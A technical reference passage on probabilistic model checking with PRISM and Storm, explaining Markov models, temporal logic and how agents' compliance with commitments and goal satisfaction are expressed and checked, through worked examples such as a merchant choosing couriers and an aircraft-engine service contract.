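# Probabilistic model checking of agents: verifying compliance and goal satisfaction

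## Markov models, temporal logic and the PRISM model checker

Probabilistic model checking is a method of formal verification for systems that involve chance. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and states a requirement in a formal language, and a program computes from the model how likely the system is to meet the requirement. Engineers have applied the method to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. It also applies to agents, which are programs, people or firms that choose their own actions. The two most important requirements here are compliance, which means that an agent keeps its obligations to others, and goal satisfaction, which means that it reaches or maintains what it aims at. An agent can rarely guarantee either, because parcels go missing, machines break down, and an autonomous agent is free to break a rule. We therefore need to know how probable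 compliance or success is, and whether that is probable enough.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the earliest work to the 1980s, when researchers found algorithms for computing the probability that a program with random steps satisfies a specification. They mainly wanted to verify randomised algorithms, in which several processes toss coins to break ties. Such algorithms are short but were very hard to prove correct on paper. Researchers have since applied the method much more widely. One team used models with more than ten billion states to check how Bluetooth devices find each other, and another used case transcripts to model who speaks to whom in the US Supreme Court. In recent years, many users have also started from a requirement and used the tool to compute how a robot or controller should act to meet it.

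### What a model checker takes in and gives back

A model checker has two inputs, a model and a property. The model lists the states the system can be in and the probabilities of moving from one to the next. The property is a requirement such as "the parcel eventually arrives". In the basic form of the method, the output is a yes or no answer to whether the probability of meeting the property reaches a threshold, the lowest probability that counts as good enough. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that current tools can also compute the probability itself, up to a stated precision. It describes the work in three steps. The tool first expands a compact description into the full set of states and transitions, then simplifies this model and solves a system of equations over it. On request, it can also produce diagnostic information, such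 as the choices that lead to the best result.

The running example is a children's board game, First Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die each stand for a kind of fruit, one moves the raven a step closer, and one lets the player pick any fruit. The roll is random, but the player chooses which fruit to take on a free pick. The full model has around 22,500 states, and the model checker computes a 0.6314 probability of winning with the best possible play.

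A tester would instead play a few thousand games and count the wins. The count is an estimate, and it holds only for the way those players happened to choose. The 2011 lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* quote Edsger Dijkstra on this limitation: "Testing can only show the presence of errors, not their absence." A model checker covers every run of the model and every way of choosing, including rare combinations that no tester would think to try. Parker, in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, considers this most valuable where chance and open choices mix, because people reason badly about the two together.

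Model checking gives complete coverage only of the model being checked. In 2005 the computer scientists McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations give the longest expected running time for Herman's algorithm, a randomised procedure that returns a network to a stable state. Model checking supported the conjecture on particular networks but could not prove it for networks of every size. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the general proof took more than ten years.

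The answer is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Volk and colleagues replaced the fair chance of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best play then wins with probability 0.4315 under the least favourable values in that range and 0.7961 under the most favourable. A small uncertainty about the die therefore changes the result more than anything the players can do. Anyone who models an agent has the same problem, and it is usually worse, because no rules fix the probability that a supplier will be late the way a game's rules fix the odds of a die.

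### Markov chains, Markov decision processes and strategies

The simplest model is the Markov chain, which has a set of states, one of them the initial state, and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. The probabilities of the moves from each state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, so anything that matters about the past must be part of the state. Labels such as "delivered" mark the states that properties refer to. In this reference, a Markov chain always moves in discrete steps.

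*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives an example with three states. The system moves from the start to an attempt with probability 1. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads back to the start. After a success, the system stays where it is or returns to the start, each with probability 0.5. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the path start, attempt, success, start has probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of an event is the total probability of all the paths on which it happens. The system first reaches success at the first attempt with probability 0.3, at the second with 0.7 × 0.3, at the third with 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 1.

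A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state s has one or more available actions, and a function P assigns to each state s and available action a a probability distribution over the next states. At each step, something selects an action, and the next state is then drawn at random from that action's distribution. The model does not assign probabilities to the choice of action. A Markov chain is the special case with exactly one action in every state.

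According to Forejt and colleagues, an open choice can represent an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel components move, details the modeller has deliberately left out, or the decisions of a controller. For an autonomous agent, an open choice most naturally represents a controller's decisions. It can often represent unknown behaviour as well, because an outsider who has to rely on the agent does not know what it will decide.

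A strategy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It may depend on the whole history, and it may choose at random. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. (Strategies are also called schedulers, policies or adversaries.) Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each event has a single probability. Without a fixed strategy, each event has a range of probabilities. The minimum probability is the greatest lower bound over all strategies, and the maximum is the least upper bound.

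A second example from the same tutorial shows such a range. A system has to carry out a task and can use a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the beginning. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. The probability that the system succeeds without ever having failed is 1 if it always uses the safe procedure, by the same endless series as before, and 0.5 if it uses the risky one on its first attempt. No strategy does worse than that, so the probability ranges from 0.5, which is guaranteed whatever the system chooses, to 1, which it can attain by choosing well.

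### Temporal logic: LTL and PCTL

Requirements on agents are mostly about order and time: pay before the goods leave, never enter the restricted area, answer every request. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for such statements. The formulas describe paths, that is, sequences of states, and four operators do most of the work. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the manual for the model checker PRISM, explains them as follows:

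- `X a` is true of a path if a holds in its second state ("next").
- `F a` is true if a holds in some state of the path ("eventually").
- `G a` is true if a holds in every state ("always").
- `a U b` is true if b holds at some point and a holds in every state before it ("until").

A step bound adds a deadline to a requirement. For example, `F<=7 a` means that `a` becomes true within seven steps. The question about the safe and risky procedures uses the until formula `!"fail" U "succ"`, which means that the procedure succeeds without failing first. The exclamation mark stands for "not".

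Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the user combine these operators freely. The formula `F ( "request" & (X "ack") )` means that at some point a request arrives and an acknowledgement follows in the next step. One operator can also apply directly to another, as in `G F "send"`, which means that from every point on the path a later "send" is still to come, so the system never stops sending messages for good. An LTL formula is either true or false of a single path, and a model checker computes the probability that the system follows a path on which the formula is true.

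Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, builds probability into the language itself. Its formulas are true or false of states. Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues, in *A Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems*, who use PCTL to state requirements on agents under norms, set out the grammar:

- A state formula φ is `true`, a label, "not φ", "φ and φ", or P∼p(ψ), where ∼ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥, and p is a number from 0 to 1.
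- A path formula ψ is X φ, φ U φ, or φ U φ with a step bound.

The operators F and G are shorthand. For example, "eventually a" is the same as "true until a". In PRISM's notation, the formula `P>=0.6 [ F<=10 q ]` means that the probability of q becoming true within ten steps is at least 0.6.

Because P∼p(ψ) is a state formula, it can occur inside another one. For example, `P>=0.9 [ F P>=0.99 [ G !"error" ] ]` holds if, with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches a state from which it will avoid errors forever with probability at least 0.99. LTL cannot nest probabilities in this way. PCTL, however, requires a P around every temporal operator, so `G F "send"` is not a PCTL formula. Most requirements on agents are simple enough to express in either logic, and PRISM accepts both.

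### PRISM and Storm

PRISM, short for "probabilistic symbolic model checker", is a free program. Work on it began at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release came out in 2001, according to its developers' slides for the ETAPS computer science conferences' test-of-time award for tools (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024, *PRISM*). The developers count more than 400 case studies. The current version, PRISM 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026.

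A model in the PRISM language consists of modules, and each module has variables with a finite range of values. The values of all the variables at one moment make up the state. Guarded commands describe how the state changes. The manual of PRISM gives this one:

```
[] x=0 -> 0.8:(x'=0) + 0.2:(x'=1);
```

The part before the arrow is the guard, the condition under which the command is available. The part after the arrow lists the possible updates with their probabilities, where x' is the new value of x. So when x is 0, it stays at 0 with probability 0.8 and becomes 1 with probability 0.2. The square brackets at the front can hold the name of an action.

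Systems with several agents need several modules, which parallel composition joins into a single model. Each state of the joint model combines one state from each module. In the manual's example, two identical processes share a resource. Each is idle (0), waiting (1) or using the resource (2), and the guard on the move from 1 to 2 lets a process start using the resource only if the other is not using it. A module can read the variables of other modules but can change only its own, which suits agents that can observe each other but control only themselves.

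The model type determines how PRISM treats the order in which processes move. If the file begins with the keyword `mdp`, the order is left open, and a property has to hold for every order. If it begins with `dtmc`, for "discrete-time Markov chain", PRISM gives each available command the same probability. When both processes are idle, the joint system then stays in the same state with probability 0.8, and each process starts waiting with probability 0.1. Two modules can also move together if they have commands with the same action name. Neither can then take that action without the other, which is how a modeller would represent a handover of goods or the signing of a contract.

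The other main tool is Storm, which Volk and colleagues describe as about a decade old, fast, and easy to use from Python. Its newest release, 1.13.0, came out on 16 May 2026 (Storm, 2026). Storm handles Markov chains and MDPs, accepts both PCTL and LTL, and reads models in the PRISM language, which has become the common language of the field. The two tools also share a file format for fully expanded models. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (*UMB*, 2026) designed it because each tool had previously used its own text formats, which were slow to read and write. Users can therefore check a result with a second, separately written program.

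### A worked example: one merchant, two couriers

Suppose that a merchant owes a customer a delivery, a simple case of a commitment by a debtor to a creditor. The merchant can hire one of two couriers. Courier A delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 and loses it with probability 0.1. Courier B delivers it with probability 0.6, loses it with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.3 brings it back, so that the merchant can choose again. In PRISM the whole situation takes one module:

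```
mdp

module merchant
  // 0 = merchant has the parcel, 1 = delivered, 2 = lost
  s : [0..2] init 0;

  [courierA] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [courierB] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=0);
  [done]     s>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "delivered" = s=1;
label "lost" = s=2;
```

The first two commands have the same guard, so the merchant can choose between them. The third leaves the state unchanged. The model includes it because the paths of an MDP never end, so each state must still have a transition after the parcel has arrived or disappeared.

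The model is small enough to solve by hand. Take first a merchant who always hires B, and let p be the probability that the parcel eventually arrives. B delivers at once with probability 0.6. With probability 0.3 the merchant is back at the beginning and has the same probability p ahead of him. Therefore

p = 0.6 + 0.3p, so 0.7p = 0.6 and p = 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857.

A merchant who hires A straight away delivers with probability 0.9. B does worse, even though it sometimes allows a second try, because every try with B carries its own risk of loss. Leaving aside the tries that return the parcel to the shop, B loses one parcel in seven, and A loses one in ten.

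No strategy gives a delivery probability outside the range between these two values. The merchant gets a second choice only if B has brought the parcel back, and a third only if B has done so twice. A strategy without coin-tossing is therefore either "always B" or "B for the first n tries, then A". In the second case the probability of delivery is 6/7 + 0.3ⁿ × 3/70, which is 0.9 for n = 0, 0.87 for n = 1 and 0.861 for n = 2, and approaches 0.857 as n grows. If the merchant tosses coins to choose, the probability is a weighted average of these strategies' values.

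PRISM offers two kinds of query for such a model. A query with a bound, such as `P>=0.85 [ F "delivered" ]`, returns true or false. In an MDP it is true only if the bound holds for all strategies, so PRISM in effect compares the bound with the minimum probability. The queries `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` return the minimum and the maximum themselves, which PRISM usually approaches by repeated calculation rather than by algebra. In both cases the tool by default gives the answer for the initial state, as PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* specifies. For the merchant the answers are:

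| Query | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmin=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.857 | always hire B |
| `Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]` | 0.9 | hire A at once |
| `P>=0.85 [ F "delivered" ]` | true | every strategy reaches 0.85 |
| `P>=0.88 [ F "delivered" ]` | false | some strategies reach 0.88 |
| `P>=0.95 [ F "delivered" ]` | false | no strategy reaches 0.95 |

The last two rows are both false, but for different reasons. At 0.95 the merchant cannot meet the threshold, and only a better courier would help. At 0.88 he can meet it by hiring A, but the model does not require him to. Only the maximum probability distinguishes the two cases. The "false" at 0.88 also does not mean that the opposite is true. `P<0.88 [ F "delivered" ]` is false as well, because a merchant who hires A delivers with probability 0.9.

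The keyword at the top of the file matters just as much. With `dtmc` in place of `mdp`, PRISM would display a warning and treat the choice of courier as a fair coin toss on every try. The probability of delivery would then be a single number, 0.75/0.85 ≈ 0.882, and the threshold of 0.88 would appear to be met. But nobody has checked whether the merchant chooses couriers this way. A customer who knows nothing about how he chooses can count on a probability of only 0.857.

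## How compliance and goal satisfaction are written as formulas

The model of the merchant with two couriers represented his obligation only as a parcel owed to a customer. Real obligations change over time. A merchant usually owes nothing until the customer has paid, the customer may release him from the obligation, and a refund may make up for a lost parcel. A formula for compliance therefore has to refer to the state of the obligation as well as the state of the parcel.

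Günay, Liu and Zhang (2016), in *PROMOCA*, designed a modelling language that represents both. The language and the tool that checks its models are both called ProMoca. A model describes a set of commitments, the agent being checked (the target agent), and that agent's beliefs about how the other agents behave. The tool translates the model into an MDP and checks compliance and goal satisfaction. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999) had already presented a way to test an agent's behaviour against commitments specified in temporal logic, but most work on commitments had left out uncertainty.

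### The life cycle of a commitment

Günay and colleagues write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor undertakes to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. For example, C(merchant, customer, goods-purchased, goods-delivered) means that the merchant undertakes to deliver the goods if the customer buys them. Several commitments that together govern an interaction form a commitment protocol. At any moment, each commitment is in one of eight states:

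| State | How the commitment gets there |
|---|---|
| null | The debtor has not created it yet. |
| conditional | The debtor creates it. It now works like an offer. |
| expired | The antecedent fails to come true, for example because the customer misses the payment deadline. |
| active | The antecedent comes true, and the debtor now owes the consequent. |
| fulfilled | The debtor's side of the bargain comes true. |
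| violated | The debtor fails to deliver what he owes, or cancels. |
| released | The creditor lets the debtor off, before or after the commitment becomes active. |
| compensated | The debtor makes amends for a violation, for example with a refund. |

Anyone can bring about a condition. The customer's bank may pay on the customer's behalf, and a courier may deliver for the merchant. A commitment also does not force the debtor to do anything. The debtor may sell the goods to someone else at a better price, or bad weather may stop the delivery, and both count as violations. Some promises are impossible to keep from the moment they are made. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notion of commitment to language-model agents, and its standard example is a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow when it will not run again until the user writes.

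An achievement commitment, such as a delivery, requires the consequent to come true before a deadline. A maintenance commitment, such as an internet provider's promise of a month of service, requires the consequent to stay true until an end condition occurs. ProMoca also has subscriptions, templates that produce a separate commitment for each period, such as each month of a yearly contract.

### The aircraft-engine model

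The main example in the paper is a contract for servicing aircraft engines. A manufacturer sells an engine to an airline operator and has to keep it running. The operator pays a service fee and supplies data on how the engine is performing. The manufacturer buys spare parts from two suppliers, but may use only parts that the aerospace agency monitoring the airline has approved. The manufacturer is the target agent, and has four kinds of commitment to the operator:

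- **c-1** (achievement): if the operator pays for the engine by the payment deadline, the manufacturer delivers it by the delivery deadline.
- **c-2** (maintenance): after delivery, the manufacturer keeps the engine operational for a year. Time in maintenance does not count against it.
- **c-3** (achievement): if the manufacturer violates c-2, it repairs the engine and pays a penalty. Fulfilling c-3 changes the state of c-2 from violated to compensated.
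- **c-4** (a subscription with twelve monthly instances): if the operator pays the month's fee and sends the month's report, the manufacturer services the engine on time.

The manufacturer's behaviour consists of if-then rules, which can contain probabilities and open choices. When a monthly service falls due and the parts are in stock, the manufacturer finishes on time with probability 0.99. If it has to order parts, the probability is still 0.99 when the supplier delivers them on time, but falls to 0.75 when they arrive late. If no parts arrive, there is no service.

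The manufacturer's beliefs about the suppliers have the same form as its own behaviour. It believes that the first supplier delivers on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. It expects the second supplier to deliver late with probability 0.95 and to fail altogether with probability 0.05, and so uses this supplier only if the agency has not approved the first one. Multiplying along the paths and adding the results gives the probability of fulfilling one month's service commitment:

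| Situation | Probability of service on time |
|---|---|
| Parts in stock | 0.99 |
| Parts from the first supplier | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.942 |
| Parts from the second supplier | 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 |

The manufacturer does not know how many parts a service will use, so the model has an open choice after each service between "all parts gone" and "some left".

### Compliance and weak compliance

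The formula for compliance uses LTL inside a single P operator. In PRISM's notation, with `=>` for "if … then" and `|` for "or", it is:

```
P>=θ [ G ( "active" => F ( "fulfilled" | "released" ) ) ]
```

In plain words, with probability at least θ, whenever the commitment is active, the debtor will eventually fulfil it or the creditor will release the debtor from it. Each commitment in which the target agent is the debtor has one such formula, all with the same threshold θ. The agent complies with the protocol if all of these formulas are true.

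Weak compliance also accepts amends:

```
P>=θ [ G ( "active" => F ( "fulfilled" | "released" | "compensated" ) ) ]
```

The weak formula holds if, with probability at least θ, whenever the commitment is active, it eventually ends in fulfilment, release or compensation. If the manufacturer lets an engine break down but then repairs it and pays the penalty, that run fails the strict formula but passes the weak one.

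As is usual for an MDP, ProMoca compares the threshold θ with the minimum probability. Suppose that the operator always pays and reports, the agency has approved the first supplier, and θ is 0.95. The model doesn't specify whether the manufacturer has parts in stock. The probability is 0.99 with parts and 0.942 without them, so the minimum is 0.942 and the manufacturer fails. It would pass if θ were 0.9. If the agency approves only the second supplier, the manufacturer fails at both thresholds.

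### The four kinds of goal

An agent's goals are separate from its commitments. A merchant may want a positive bank balance without owing it to anyone. ProMoca distinguishes goals that an agent wants to reach from those it wants to maintain. It also distinguishes persistent goals, which last for the agent's whole life, from one-time goals, which apply only after a precondition is met. In the formulas, `sat` is the condition the agent wants, `pre` is the precondition, and `ter` is the condition that ends the goal.

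| Goal | Formula | In plain words: with probability at least θ … |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent achievement | `P>=θ [ G F "sat" ]` | … the condition comes true again and again, without end. |
| Persistent maintenance | `P>=θ [ G "sat" ]` | … the condition is true all the time. |
| One-time achievement | `P>=θ [ G ( "pre" => ( !"ter" U "sat" ) ) ]` | … whenever the precondition holds, the condition comes true, and the goal does not end before that. |
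| One-time maintenance | `P>=θ [ G ( "pre" => ( "sat" U "ter" ) ) ]` | … whenever the precondition holds, the condition stays true until the goal ends. |

A merchant who wants to clear old phone models out of his warehouse has a persistent achievement goal, because old stock keeps accumulating. Keeping a positive bank balance is a persistent maintenance goal. The engine manufacturer's wish to deliver once the operator has paid is a one-time achievement goal. Its precondition is that c-1 is active, and it ends if the delivery fails or comes late. An internet provider that wants to keep a subscriber online has a one-time maintenance goal. The agent satisfies its goals if each goal's formula is true.

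Deadlines work slightly differently for goals and commitments. ProMoca checks the deadline first when it updates an achievement commitment, so an engine that arrives in the step in which the deadline passes is too late. The until formula for a one-time achievement goal is still true in that case. If the goal and the commitment had the same deadline, the manufacturer would reach its goal but violate its commitment with the same delivery.

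The definition of goal satisfaction also uses the word "can" (the agent "can satisfy its goals"), which does not quite fit the minimum probability that ProMoca computes. ProMoca would therefore report that the merchant with two couriers fails his goal at a threshold of 0.88, although he can meet it by hiring courier A. The maximum probability would fit "can" better, but it would be too generous in a model with several agents, because it is calculated as if all the other agents also made their open choices in the target agent's favour.

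### The 2015 definitions and the twelve-month contract

A year earlier, Günay, Song and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Analysis of Commitment Protocols Using Probabilistic Model Checking*, had defined three related properties for a different purpose. They wanted to help an agent decide, while it is running, whether to join a new protocol. Their example is a seller who promises goods to a buyer and depends on a provider to supply them. The seller believes that the buyer will pay with probability 0.9 and refuse with probability 0.1. In their account, it is rational for the agent to join if three properties hold:

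- **Conformance:** the probability of ending in a state where all of the agent's own commitments are fulfilled or expired is above a threshold.
- **Achievement:** the probability of ending in a state where all of the agent's goals hold is above a threshold.
- **Benefit:** the probability of ending in a state where the agent has gained more than it has spent is above a threshold.

All three concern final states, from which no further move is possible. ProMoca's models have none, because its agents run forever. A definition based on final states is simple, but it does not cover what happens along the way. A firm whose balance is positive at the end may have been bankrupt earlier, and only a formula about the whole path, such as `G "sat"`, can rule this out. The benefit property also does not account for the size of gains and losses. An agent that gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with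 probability 0.1 passes at a threshold of 0.8, although it loses 9.1 on average.

Conformance and compliance sound like the same property, but they can give opposite answers. Suppose that the engine manufacturer always has parts in stock and the operator always pays and reports. The manufacturer then keeps each of the twelve monthly service commitments with probability 0.99. Suppose also that the months are independent and that the threshold is 0.95. ProMoca evaluates twelve formulas, each with probability 0.99, so the manufacturer complies. Conformance requires all twelve commitments to be kept on the same run, and the probability of that is

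0.99¹² ≈ 0.886,

so the manufacturer does not conform. To reach 0.95 for the whole year, it would have to keep each month's commitment with a probability of about 0.9957.

The gap depends on how failures in different months are related. If a single cause, such as a strike, made the manufacturer fail in either all twelve months or none, the probability of a perfect year would be 0.99. If no two failures fell in the same year, it would be 1 − 12 × 0.01 = 0.88. The twelve separate formulas are the same in all three cases, so ProMoca's compliance property cannot distinguish them. This limitation matters for the engine contract, because a late service in one month increases the risk of engine trouble in later months.

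Either definition can be right, depending on how the operator responds to a late service. An operator that wants a refund for each late service needs a separate probability for each month, whereas one that will cancel the contract after the first late service needs the probability that no service is late all year. The modeller can express the second requirement in LTL too, by joining the twelve conditions with `&` inside a single P operator.

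At the same threshold, conformance is stricter than compliance. If all commitments end a run fulfilled or expired, each also meets the compliance condition on that run, so the probability that all end this way cannot exceed any of the twelve separate compliance probabilities. Even with a single commitment, an agent can comply without conforming. An agent that never creates the commitment meets ProMoca's formula, but the commitment ends in the null state, which is neither fulfilled nor expired, so the agent does not conform.

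### Compliance without doing anything

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if a commitment never becomes active, the compliance formula is true with probability 1, whatever the agent would have done had it become active. For example, a merchant counts as fully compliant if it never makes an offer or if its customers never pay.

This well-known problem in model checking is called vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) illustrates it with the requirement that every request receives an acknowledgement, which is true of any system that never produces a request. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, found the same pattern in trained agents. In a small grid world called FrozenLake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it steps on a certain square, it must later visit a reset square. Two eight-move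 routes satisfy the specification with probability 1. One crosses that square and then visits the reset square, while the other goes around it and so never has to reset.

Partial inactivity is a more serious problem than total inactivity, which is easy to notice. Günay and colleagues explain the threshold as the lowest acceptable probability of fulfilment once a commitment has become active. But their formula measures the probability that the whole "if … then" statement is true, and the statement is true on every run where the commitment stays inactive. Suppose a commitment becomes active with probability 0.05 and the agent then always breaks it. The statement is true on the other 95 per cent of runs, so the agent complies at a threshold of 0.95 even though it never fulfils the commitment.

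Compensation is especially vulnerable to this, because a commitment to compensate becomes active only after another commitment has been violated. Suppose the manufacturer violates c-2 with probability 0.1 and compensates for half of these violations. The weak formula for c-2 is then true with probability 0.95. The formula for c-3, the commitment to compensate, has the same probability of being true, because in nine runs out of ten there is nothing to compensate for. At a threshold of 0.95, the manufacturer weakly complies with respect to these two commitments, although half of the operators whose engines fail receive no compensation.

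Bacchiani's remedy is to make the duty impossible to perform and check whether the specification still holds. For the compliance formula, this means replacing "fulfilled or released" with a condition that is always false. The formula then reduces to `G !"active"`, which holds when the commitment never becomes active. In the example of the agent that always breaks its word, this has probability 0.95, which is enough to meet the threshold on its own, so the agent's conduct after activation made no difference to the result.

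A modeller can also measure the right quantity directly. In a Markov chain, the probability of fulfilment given activation is a ratio of two queries, a form that the manual of PRISM uses for conditional probabilities:

```
P=? [ F "fulfilled" ] / P=? [ F "active" ]
```

In the example the result is 0 divided by 0.05, which is 0. In an MDP the ratio is unreliable, because the two probabilities may come from different strategies. A nested formula avoids this:

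```
P>=1 [ G ( "activated" => P>=0.95 [ F ( "fulfilled" | "released" ) ] ) ]
```

The formula means that in every state that the system can reach with positive probability and in which the commitment has just become active, the probability of fulfilment or release from then on is at least 0.95. PRISM accepts formulas of this shape, as Mavridou (2025) reported in *Question about time-bounded operators* on the tool's user forum. The label "activated" should apply only at the moment of activation. With the label "active", the bound would also have to hold later, when things may already have gone wrong. For the engine manufacturer that orders from the first supplier, the probability of fulfilment or release is 0.942 at activation, but only 0.75 once the parts have arrived late. With "active", the manufacturer would therefore fail at a threshold of 0.9, even though the 0.942 already takes the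 risk of late delivery into account.

Trivial compliance is sometimes acceptable. Many protocols contain commitments for emergencies, which ideally never become active. Günay and colleagues also mention an earlier framework, REGULA, in which a commitment counts as safe for the debtor if, among other cases, the debtor can prevent it from becoming active. This helps a debtor who worries about taking on too much, but it also lets the debtor avoid supplying goods that the creditor wants. Checking goals alongside commitments partly addresses this problem, since a merchant who makes no offers complies but never receives a payment. The check works only for persistent goals, because the formulas for one-time goals have the same "if … then" form as those for commitments and are also true if the precondition never holds.

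### Goals that never end

The formula for a one-time maintenance goal, `"sat" U "ter"`, has the opposite fault and can count a goal as failed even when the agent does everything right. The until operator requires its second part to become true at some point. Suppose an internet provider signs up a subscriber on a contract with no end date and keeps the connection running forever. The end condition never occurs, so the formula is false and the goal counts as failed. Günay and colleagues write that one-time goals "might" have a termination condition, which suggests that some have none. For those goals, the formula is false whenever the precondition holds.

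PRISM has an operator that solves the problem. Weak until, `"sat" W "ter"`, is true if "sat" stays true until "ter" occurs, and also if "sat" stays true forever. The corrected goal is:

```
P>=θ [ G ( "pre" => ( "sat" W "ter" ) ) ]
```

The same difficulty affects compliance. ProMoca moves a maintenance commitment to the fulfilled state only when its end condition occurs. If that never happens, the commitment stays active forever, and the compliance formula is false even though the debtor has done nothing wrong. For maintenance commitments, `G !"violated"` would be a better requirement. It would not work for achievement commitments without a deadline, because a debtor could postpone delivery forever without violating the commitment. Neither problem arises in the engine example, provided that the model lets the year end.

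### "Infinitely often" and the daily chance of a payment

Günay and colleagues illustrate goal satisfaction with NetBill, a protocol for buying goods online. A merchant has the persistent achievement goal of receiving payments and believes that a customer buys something each day with probability 0.5. According to the paper, the merchant satisfies this goal at a threshold of 0.25 but fails it at 0.75, because 0.5 lies between the two.

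The formula `G F "paid"`, which means that payments never stop for good, gives a different result. The probability of going n days without a payment is 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so another payment eventually arrives with probability 1. The same is true after every payment, so payments arrive infinitely often with probability 1, and the merchant meets every threshold, including 0.75. The result would be the same if the daily chance of payment were one in a thousand.

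The daily chance needs a formula about the next day. The following model takes one step per day:

```
dtmc

module customer
  paid : bool init false;
  [day] true -> 0.5:(paid'=true) + 0.5:(paid'=false);
endmodule

label "paid" = paid;
```

Different queries on this model give quite different answers:

| Query | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ G F "paid" ]` | 1 | payments never stop for good |
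| `P=? [ X "paid" ]` | 0.5 | a payment comes tomorrow |
| `P=? [ F<=7 "paid" ]` | 0.992 | a payment comes within a week |
| `P>=1 [ G P>=0.25 [ X "paid" ] ]` | true | on every day, the chance of a payment the next day is at least 0.25 |
| `P>=1 [ G P>=0.75 [ X "paid" ] ]` | false | on every day, the chance of a payment the next day is at least 0.75 |

The last two rows reproduce the answers in the NetBill illustration, so the nested formula is the right one for it. If a day takes several steps in the model, the modeller can label the first step of each day and replace `X` with a step bound.

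A formula can also measure the long-run share of days with a payment. PRISM's *Property Specification* describes a separate operator for this in Markov chains, and `S=? [ "paid" ]` also gives 0.5 here. The two approaches differ if the chance of a payment varies from day to day. For example, a customer who always pays every second day has a long-run share of 0.5, but on half of the days the chance of a payment the next day is 0.

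The formula `G F "sat"` is still useful for measuring the risk of a permanent loss. Suppose that on the first day the merchant loses his licence for good with probability 0.2, and otherwise trades as before. The probability of infinitely many payments is then 0.8, which meets the threshold of 0.75 but not the threshold of 0.85.

Persistent maintenance goals have the reverse problem. If a firm's balance turns negative with probability 0.001 on any given day, it will eventually turn negative with probability 1 over an endless run. `G "sat"` therefore has probability 0, and the firm fails at every threshold above 0, however small the daily risk. The bounded formula `G<=365 "sat"` has probability 0.694, which is the chance that the balance never turns negative during a year. For an agent that runs forever, a probability between 0 and 1 usually requires either a time limit or a risk that eventually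 goes away.

### Whose probabilities

All of these results depend on the target agent's beliefs about the other agents. The merchant without a van cannot deliver anything himself, so his compliance depends entirely on what he believes about the courier. Günay and colleagues leave the modeller to set the probabilities by intuition or from data such as past delivery records, and ProMoca does not check whether they are accurate.

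A small change in a belief can reverse the result. Let s be the probability that the first supplier delivers on time. With no parts in stock, the manufacturer completes a month's service on time with probability

0.99s + 0.75(1 − s) = 0.75 + 0.24s.

At a threshold of 0.95, this is enough only if s is at least 0.833. The manufacturer in the paper believes that s is 0.8, so it does not comply. If it believed that s was 0.85, the probability would be 0.954 and it would comply, even though its own conduct would be the same. An operator with a lower opinion of the supplier could check the same contract and reach the opposite conclusion without either of them miscalculating. Saying that the manufacturer complies therefore means that it complies if the suppliers behave as it believes they do.

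A modeller who has no good estimate of a probability can use an open choice instead, since ProMoca allows both in beliefs. This avoids relying on a guess but makes the result much more pessimistic. If the model leaves open whether the first supplier delivers on time or late, the minimum probability of service on time falls from 0.942 to 0.75, because the calculation must include the case where that supplier is always late.

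## Other properties that can be checked: deadlines, costs, knowledge and strategic ability

Compliance and goal satisfaction concern whether something happens. A merchant also cares when the parcel arrives and what the courier charges, and a customer may want to know what the merchant can guarantee if the courier has interests of its own. Checking some of these properties requires only another operator in the formula, while checking others requires a different kind of model.

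### Deadlines, costs and long-run averages

In the merchant model with two couriers, each delivery attempt takes one step, so `F<=2 "delivered"` means that the parcel arrives by the second attempt. A merchant who always hires courier B meets this deadline with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.857 without a deadline. Courier A never brings a parcel back, so the probability of delivery with A is 0.9 in both cases. The bound is in steps, so the modeller has to decide how much time a step represents. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes probabilistic timed automata, which are MDPs with continuously running clocks, for agents whose actions take varying amounts of time.

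To represent costs, the modeller attaches numbers to states or actions. PRISM calls these numbers rewards even when they are costs. Suppose that courier A charges 5 per attempt and courier B charges 2:

```
rewards "cost"
  [courierA] true : 5;
  [courierB] true : 2;
endrewards

label "settled" = s>0;
```

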